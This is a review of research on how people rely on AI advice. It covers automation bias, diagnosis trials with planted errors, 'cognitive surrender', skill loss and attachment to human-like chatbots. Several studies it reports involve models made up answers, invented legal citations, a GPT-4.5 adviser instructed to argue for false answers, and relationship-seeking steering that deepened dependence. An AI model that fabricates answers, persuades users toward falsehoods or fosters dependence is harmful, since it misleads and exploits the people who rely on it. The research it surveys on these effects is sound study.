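Logs of real conversations cover far more people but don't include a record of which AI answers were correct. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 exchanges that people had shared publicly or agreed to have recorded. In 368,644 of these, the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified 28.7% of those replies as asking for support or confirmation, or disputing the answer. In the rest, the user continued without doing any of these.

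The 71.3% figure is not an over-reliance rate, because it doesn't show which answers were wrong. If 15% of the answers were wrong, the users who raised questions could have caught every error or none, so the over-reliance rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Users who carried on may have checked elsewhere, and a user who asked "Are you sure?" only consulted the system that had made the claim. One person reviewed samples of the replies that the sorting model had labeled as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

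The transcripts are better evidence of where people question the assistants and what sources the answers give them. Questioning was concentrated in some conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the most skeptical tenth had questioning rates above 70%, and these highly skeptical conversations were more common in technical help than in writing. By an imperfect automatic count, the assistants referred to research, experts or another authority in about 32% of answers, but only 1.3% of answers in the records contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were exported.

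### What surveys can show

Questionnaires mostly measure trust, which is an attitude, while reliance is behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. The pilots who shut down an engine and later wrote that the warning message was not enough are an extreme case of the mismatch between what people report and what they do.

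A person can also distrust a system and use it anyway because their employer requires it or time is short. Surveys are still the easiest way to learn about these reasons, since click logs don't record them.

### Algorithm aversion and the opposite finding

Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice from a machine that one would accept from a person, so under-reliance alone does not establish it. The kidney specialists and their colleagues left 93 mistakes uncorrected although GPT-5 had the right answer, but they might have ignored a human consultant just as often. As with automation bias, testing for algorithm aversion requires an experiment that varies the source of the advice.

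The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who had people choose whether to stake a bonus on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They gave the advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. The preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experts in forecasting relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

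The findings on "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants turned away from a model after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg's had not seen the algorithm make any. A review by Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020) reports that aversion is also stronger when an algorithm makes the decision instead of advising, when the human alternative is an expert, and when that alternative is one's own judgment. Later summaries describe the evidence as mixed and treat neither reaction as the norm.

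On this account, an experienced doctor who has caught a few bad summaries is more likely to develop aversion than a member of the public asking about an unfamiliar subject. Experience with the particular system may matter more than the profession. The radiologists who deferred so heavily in the mammogram experiment had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

### When a person and an AI beat both alone

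*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines two standards that can be used to judge joint accuracy. Human augmentation means that a person does better with the AI than alone, and synergy means that the two together do better than either would alone. Persons A and B both achieve augmentation but not synergy, because neither is more accurate with the AI than the AI is by itself.

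A meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expresses differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be compared. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of people alone and AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear difference in the second comparison.

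The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination scored 0.46 above people alone when they outperformed the AI, but 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People recognized birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI's accuracy without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

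If the mistakes in the worked example were independent, the person, the AI, or both would be right in 95.5% of cases. Persons A and B fall far short of that because they can't tell whose answer is right in a given case.

Medical trials have mostly followed the pattern for a strong AI. The best-known early one is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), who gave 50 US doctors an hour for up to six cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. It made no significant difference, though GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group. Later trials found real benefits, including *From Tool to Teammate*, which tested a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate on diagnosis. Bentegeac and colleagues report its results alongside their own:

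| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4, reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, GPT-4, accuracy | 75% | 82% and 85% in two workflows | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5, right diagnosis among top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Goh's trial is weak evidence that chatbots don't help doctors. Its margin of error runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that nobody tested the proposed explanations, such as doctors writing poor prompts or dismissing correct suggestions. The researchers refined the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone, while the doctors wrote their own.

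The results also depend on the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* gave 92 doctors cases in which they had to decide what to do for a patient. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. In all of these trials, someone had already gathered and written up the facts, so a high score for the AI alone doesn't show that it could replace a doctor who has to examine the patient.

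In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone but 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone, so the shortfall persists with generative AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples of the work.

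The new analysis links better joint results to having the person and the AI do different parts of a task, but this is still only a correlation. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to settle the question. Telling people afterward whether they were right may also improve results, though most experiments don't do this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the 2024 collection and found tentative evidence of better results where people received such feedback.

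Conversation may help too. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a chatbot. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and a small Llama model 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16, and each pairing was more accurate than either the person or the model alone. People improved even on questions the model couldn't answer by itself. The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI.

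Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice and explanations but couldn't reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The two datasets also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so conversation may not fully explain the difference in results. And conversation doesn't guarantee success, since participants in the study by Bean and colleagues talked with their models and still did far worse than the models alone.

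Another approach combines answers from people and models, so no one has to judge the AI's advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and models. Groups that combined both were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because people and models tend to make different mistakes. Adding even one model to a group of doctors improved accuracy.

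## What experiments show about people using generative AI

Several research groups have deliberately given people wrong advice from a model and compared their results with those of people who had good advice or none. This comparison isolates the effect of wrong answers, which can't be seen in an average over right and wrong ones.

### A trial with AI-trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate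 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other doctors, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

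These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted scores on the cases with errors were about 23 points lower, and the doctors still ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of them. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal summary service NEJM Clinician, so the errors presumably lowered scores more among the doctors who read them.

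The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference is between doctors given bad advice and doctors given good advice. Doctors given no advice might have scored between the two groups or below both. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, adds another safeguard for doctors with AI training.

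### Wrong advice from a colleague

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the aim was to measure automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a human colleague has the same effect. If so, the lost points are just as dangerous for patients, but they show how much bad advice harms diagnosis, whatever its source, rather than an effect specific to AI.

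A trial with four groups of doctors would settle this question. Two groups would read recommendations they believed came from ChatGPT, one set with planted errors and one without. The other two would read the same texts but believe a colleague had written them. If the errors lowered scores equally under both labels, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. Only an extra drop under the ChatGPT label would be due to automation. The trial would need many more than 44 doctors, because the difference between two drops is harder to measure than either drop alone.

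The consulting firm BCG used part of this design with more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals. They all checked the same flawed document, which the researchers attributed to a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee" (Fortune, 2026). People who believed it came from the AI employee found fewer errors and were more inclined to blame the AI than themselves for a mistake. Since the text was identical, the label must have made the difference. But an AI with a name and a job title may affect people differently from a plain chatbot, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the doctors.

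Two other experiments compared advisers that actually differed. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with either a language model or another participant. People trusted the model 83% of the time and the human adviser 65%. However, the human advisers wrote their own arguments, and the model may have written better ones. In Fu and Hanaki (2024), *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, students estimated how much of a partly machine-written news article a human had written. They relied more on both ChatGPT and linguistic experts than on fellow students. A doctor's senior colleague is closer to the experts, so neither result refutes the objection.

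### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can say so, but they mostly stop doing this when AI offers them an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Little online text mentions such details, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always made up an answer.

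In the first experiment, people could ask the live model each question. In the next three, those who asked for advice saw one of three wrong answers that the model had given earlier, and in the last one the advice appeared without anyone asking. Some participants in the last three experiments won 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

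| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, with money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones than people without it. If they had used the advice only on questions they would otherwise have declined to answer, they would have had just as many correct answers as the people without AI. So some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. They were also much more confident. In the second experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

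Money helped somewhat. In the third experiment, where a reminder of the payments appeared with every question, people asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and they got 16% right instead of 11%. Money also led people to decline to answer more often, but by about as much without AI as with it, so the gap between the two groups didn't shrink. Under these rules, answering earns money on average only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. At the rates in the table, a person with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions of the third experiment, and a person without it about 3 cents. These amounts are small, though the basic payment was only 30 pence, and larger sums might have more effect.

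Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. They are right about the outcome but not about the participants' reasoning. Participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and someone who has often got good answers from chatbots could reasonably expect another one. If the model were right nine times out of ten, fewer "I don't know" answers would be an improvement. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether these answers drop as much when the advice is usually right.

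The error rate also doesn't show how often current models are wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were often right on the others. People who behaved the same way with those models would have lost less.

### "Cognitive surrender"

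Questions that people can check in their heads make a fairer test. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a wrong answer that seems right at first. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Anyone who adds up the two prices can see the mistake.

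In their first experiment, 121 people attempted seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult GPT-4o within the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

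| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, wrong answer | 31.5% |

Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and right ones raised it by about 25. With a chatbot that was right half the time, they would average about 51%, still better than they did alone. If their behavior stayed the same, a chatbot would lower their accuracy only if it was right on fewer than about 36% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% compared with 65%), and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

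Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a specific task, such as a sum, but keeps control of the reasoning. They consider it broader than automation bias because it is a general disposition to stop deliberating rather than a particular kind of error.

The experiments support this less directly than the name "surrender" suggests. Across all three, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer gave that answer 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. But the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tempts people anyway, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who "surrendered" would have written 10 cents without help. Others may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.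 The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the rate at which people agreed with it.

A rise of one standard deviation in trust in AI multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer from the chatbot by about 3.5, while the same rise in scores on a short intelligence test cut the odds by about three quarters. People who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% right when its answer was right, but only 12% when it was wrong. A doctor with too many patients faces much the same problem, because the time pressure that makes the help more useful also makes it harder to check.

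### Money and feedback together

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

| Correct answers | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot's answer right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot's answer wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

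With payment and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% without them, and followed slightly more of its right ones. Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduce surrender without removing it. The table also allows a less encouraging reading, because payment and feedback made people much better at solving the puzzles alone. A wrong answer from the chatbot therefore left them 19 points below their unaided level, compared with 12 points without payment and feedback. The unaided figures come from only one puzzle per person, so the gap may have widened by chance, but there is no evidence here that it narrowed.

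Everyone in the treated group got both payment and feedback, so this experiment can't separate their effects. In the film experiments, payment without feedback had only a modest effect, while the work by Jones and colleagues shows what feedback can do.

### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. People answered all of them and then discussed five with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. For each student, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations, and the student learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been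 unsure about.

Students were more likely to be persuaded by a model with a better record. In the fifth conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, one with a mixed record persuaded 80%, and one that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61%. About 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure to begin with.

People learned which models to trust only when they received the feedback. With it, they trusted consistently right models 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without it, they trusted the right ones 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48%, so the conversations alone had not helped them tell which model to believe. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the model persuaded 82% of students when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. The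 model was more persuasive when arguing for a true answer only with people who were already very confident in their own answer.

Students who had talked with the consistently wrong model noticed that it was often incorrect. The model had been instructed to mislead them, but they thought it about equally likely that its errors were unintentional.

The setting favored persuasion because the questions were hard and the model's only task was to win the argument. It also favored learning because participants found out within seconds whether the advice was right, which few people do in practice. A doctor may learn weeks later that a diagnosis was wrong, if the patient returns, and by then she may not know whether the summary, the test or her own judgment was to blame.

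Even a clear record of an AI tool's performance changes people's behavior less than it might. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The researchers picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool, so it made sense to bid what the chance was worth.

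| Failures shown | Average bid | Value if the tool keeps succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the reward multiplied by the success rate. People had to write their own descriptions, so they may have had good reason to expect more failures than they had seen. That would explain why the bids were low, but it less easily explains why they fell by only 6 cents when the value fell by 20. By this measure, people under-relied on the tools, and they undervalued a good tool much more than a poor one.

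Anthis and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether it mattered which tasks the tool failed. Language models have what researchers call a jagged frontier: they can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, because such failures make a tool seem unpredictable. The average bids in the two cases were 23 and 25 cents, which was not a significant difference. People's stated expectations of AI did fall more after failures on simple diagrams, so what they said about AI again did not match what they would pay for it.

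### Advisers backed by an organization

Most of these experiments used chatbots with no tie to a particular organization. People also use chatbots on the websites of airlines, hospitals and employers, where they may assume that the organization vouches for the answers. That assumption could lead them to check less, but customers who suspect a company's motives might check more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the research and found no good evidence either way. Few studies examine these chatbots in real use, and none establishes whether people check their answers less closely than those from a search engine or a person.

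The review by Blanchard and colleagues usefully distinguishes being skeptical of an answer, trying to verify it and relying on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. A doctor can check a summary, for instance, and still miss the error. All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. When people in the studies that examined only reliance relied on a wrong answer, the results don't show whether they had trusted it, checked it badly or had no time to check. The review also cites an experiment on product searches in which people found a language model more satisfying to use than a search engine even when their decisions were less accurate, so user satisfaction is not evidence that a model is reliable.

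### Why the results differ

The results vary partly because researchers make different comparisons. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, wrong advice looks almost three times as harmful when compared with right advice (a gap of 39.5 points) as when compared with no advice (14.3 points). The trial in Pakistan used the first comparison and the film experiments used the second. If the same ratio held for the doctors, the harm from wrong advice would be only about 5 points compared with working alone, though there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio.

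How easily people can check an answer probably matters more. The doctors had medical training, other resources and more than 12 minutes per case, and they mostly reached the right diagnosis, apparently even when the advice was wrong. Someone who has forgotten a film can't check a confident answer from memory. The puzzles fall between these two cases, because people could check the answers but many didn't see the need. Jones and colleagues likewise found that initial confidence made people harder to persuade.

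Researchers also measured different decisions. Anthis and colleagues asked what people would pay to use a tool, while the others counted who accepted an answer already on the screen. A person can be reluctant to use AI and still find its answer hard to ignore after reading it. This would explain why bids were low but rates of agreement were high. It also fits the last film experiment, where unrequested advice reduced "I don't know" answers as much as requested advice did.

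Finally, the models in these experiments were wrong far more often than a good product would be, and nobody in the experiments could be harmed by a mistake. Shaw, quoted by PsyPost, calls his experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring results from a trial in ordinary medical practice. A computer did hardly better than guessing when it tried to tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, and the two groups' notes didn't differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment.

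The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's content directly. It counts against wholesale copying, but they were looking for a general difference in the notes and planted no errors, so they could easily have missed a few wrong statements that doctors accepted. A doctor who agrees with a correct assessment will also write much the same note as one who reached it alone.

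### Invented citations and a consultant's refund

The best-known examples outside the laboratory come from courts. Judges in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the courts treat these as the lawyers' failure to check their work and don't accept the tool's error as an excuse. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

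These cases prove that trained professionals sometimes pass on false AI output that a quick search would have exposed, but they don't show how often this happens. Suppose courts had identified 1,000 filings with invented citations. That would be one in 1,000 if lawyers had used AI for a million filings, but one in 20 if they had used it for 20,000. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have used AI for, and the count of identified cases leaves out inventions that lawyers caught before filing or that no judge or opponent noticed. The count can also rise because courts are looking harder, even if lawyers have become more careful.

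Such cases also give a misleading idea of which errors are common. An invented court case is unusually easy to expose because it doesn't exist. If a model misstates a real judgment's decision, someone has to read the judgment to catch the error, which may never become a scandal. The same is true of a diagnosis missing from a patient's record.

### Effects on thinking and skill

People who accept wrong answers from AI may still be able to find the right ones. Marcoccia and colleagues argue, based on the effect of money, that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to use it. But all their evidence comes from a single short session. If people stop practicing for months, they may also lose the ability, as Bainbridge warned about operators of automated plants.

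The most widely cited evidence on this is a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers, people such as analysts and programmers who mainly handle information. They reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, and those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. These answers describe how the work feels, but they don't show that anyone became worse at thinking, because the survey didn't test skill. People may also use a tool precisely to save effort, and they are poor judges of how hard they have thought. In Skitka's flight simulator, students with an automated aid reported trying as hard as the others but missed far more events.

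*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes how a change in effort could become lasting. Each time a student hands a problem to AI and gets a plausible answer, the habit grows stronger, until she does so before thinking about the problem at all. Trust speeds this up, because a student who trusts the AI hands over more. The account is plausible, and it predicts that effort falls first and skill later. To test whether skill falls, researchers have to measure how students perform without AI.

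Suppose two classes practice algebra for a month, one of them with a chatbot. The class with the chatbot might get 90% of its homework right and the other class 75%. The class with the chatbot could easily do worse than the other on an exam without chatbots, because its homework scores reflected the chatbot's help as well as what the students had learned.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) comes closer to this kind of evidence because it examines what students retained, not only what they reported. Generative AI reduced the time students spent on math problems and how much they learned from them. The effect varied with students' age and supervision. The paper notes that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines saved a great deal of time without a similar loss. It explains the contrast in Shaw and Nave's terms, saying that older tools took over a step while a chatbot can take over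 the reasoning. That interpretation is reasonable, but students would also be expected to learn less if they simply practiced less, regardless of what they were thinking while they used the chatbot.

Using AI may keep students from acquiring a skill and cause professionals to lose one they already have. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several colonoscopy centers, which linked doctors' regular use of AI to worse performance without it. This matters to any hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the system's mistakes. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, and an aid used during an examination is quite different from a chatbot that writes summaries.

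MIT News reports that Danry and Rani, who studied people judging the news with an AI's help, concluded that the way a system interacts with its user determines whether it works "as a coach, versus as a crutch". A chatbot that asks a student for her next step gives her some of the practice she would miss if it gave her a finished solution.

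## Why human-like systems are trusted, and how attachment forms

A chatbot holds a conversation, usually in the first person and often in a friendly tone, unlike the automated aid in Skitka's flight simulator. This invites anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to a machine. The term can refer to a way of speaking, a belief, or a behavior. A doctor who says a tool "thinks" her patient has no allergies may just be speaking loosely. She may believe that the tool has a mind. Or she may check its summaries less carefully because it seems to understand medicine. The loose remark is harmless, and so is the belief if she still checks the patient's record.

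Survey answers can reflect how people talk rather than what they believe. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. Afterwards, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious. But when people described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32%), how well it understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). People who rate a chatbot as conscious seem to hold that view only weakly, at least after a short chat about everyday subjects.

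### Features that make a chatbot seem human

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts human-like behavior into building a relationship, describing internal states, presenting oneself as a person and claiming a body. Relationship-building was the most common of these in GPT-4o, excluding first-person pronouns, which were so frequent that the researchers counted them separately. The word "I" probably leads users to talk to a system as if it were a person more than it leads them to believe it is one, since it is hard to answer an "I" without saying "you".

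In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of four versions of a chatbot. They varied its presentation (a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times) and its warmth (empathy, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style). Either change alone raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and both together raised them by 0.39. The changes had no significant effect on how conscious, intelligent or competent people thought it was.

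Models may need to make stronger claims about themselves before people come to believe that AI is conscious. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested models that expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have experiences. Four weeks of conversations changed people's beliefs about whether AI in general is conscious. How a product is labeled can also affect what people believe about its mind, as *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found.

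### Trust without much more reliance

Human-like features often lead people to report more trust in a system. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people talk with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth, and how well a chatbot seemed to understand what the person was thinking, predicted both how human-like it seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not human-likeness.

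Behavior changes less. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had people play a trust game, in which a player decides how many of 100 points to give a partner who may not repay them. People gave the most human-like chatbot almost the same amount as the least human-like one, although they wrote more to it. In Brazil, participants reported more trust in the human-like versions, while in Japan they reported less trust in the version with a human-like presentation and no added warmth. These differences are tentative because each version had only about 100 participants per country. The game also measures whether people expect a chatbot to be generous, not whether they expect its facts to be right.

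A trivia game in *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether people rely on AI for facts. Fifty people saw questions and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, but not its answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up, which scored nothing. The two agents were identical except that one began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!"

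| Effect of the greetings | Average change |
|---|---|
| Perceived warmth | +33% |
| Perceived competence | +8% |
| Perceived human-likeness | +5% |
| Reliance | +1.7% |

An effect of this size would raise the number of summaries a doctor accepts from 60 in every 100 to 61 or 62. Perceived competence explained differences in reliance better than warmth or human-likeness did. People's general tendency to anthropomorphize doesn't seem to matter much either. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) found almost no correlation between that tendency and reported reliance on language models.

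Neither the trust game nor the trivia game measured how many wrong answers people accepted. The BCG experiment measured something similar, and its result is less reassuring because people found fewer errors in a document when they believed a named AI "employee" had written it. A job title suggests competence and responsibility as well as humanity, which may be why it had more effect than a friendly greeting.

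### Emotional entanglement and the OpenAI–MIT trial

Researchers studying emotional entanglement, the last of NIST's five outcomes, usually measure something narrower than harmful attachment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defines emotional dependence as distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

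Researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person was assigned text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and was told to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. By the end, people were slightly less lonely on average but also spent slightly less time with others. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

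People who used ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started at the same level. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a bad month, might have made someone both feel lonelier and use ChatGPT more.

Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, those with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those with text, even though voice is the more human-like design. This advantage shrank with heavy use. The expressive voice also led people to talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and longer use went with worse outcomes. Comparing people with equal usage leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping them talking.

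### Wanting more and liking it less

Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's personality more precisely. They found a direction in the internal numbers of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, and added or subtracted it at different strengths. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked with one version about either emotional topics or British politics, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The differences below are in points on 0-to-100 scales.

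| Rating | Relationship-seeking versus relationship-avoiding model | Emotional versus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 | – |
| Reliance, as reported by the user | +2.7 | +8.6 |

People liked moderately warm models best and were put off by very warm ones. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats made no difference to how appealing people found it, which is surprising because companies advertise memory as making assistants more personal. The topic of conversation affected reported reliance more than the model's personality did, partly because the questions asked about wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice. People have more reason to do either after talking about their own lives than after debating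 policy.

The warm models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than that comparison suggests, because most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and sadness also increased with the cold models.

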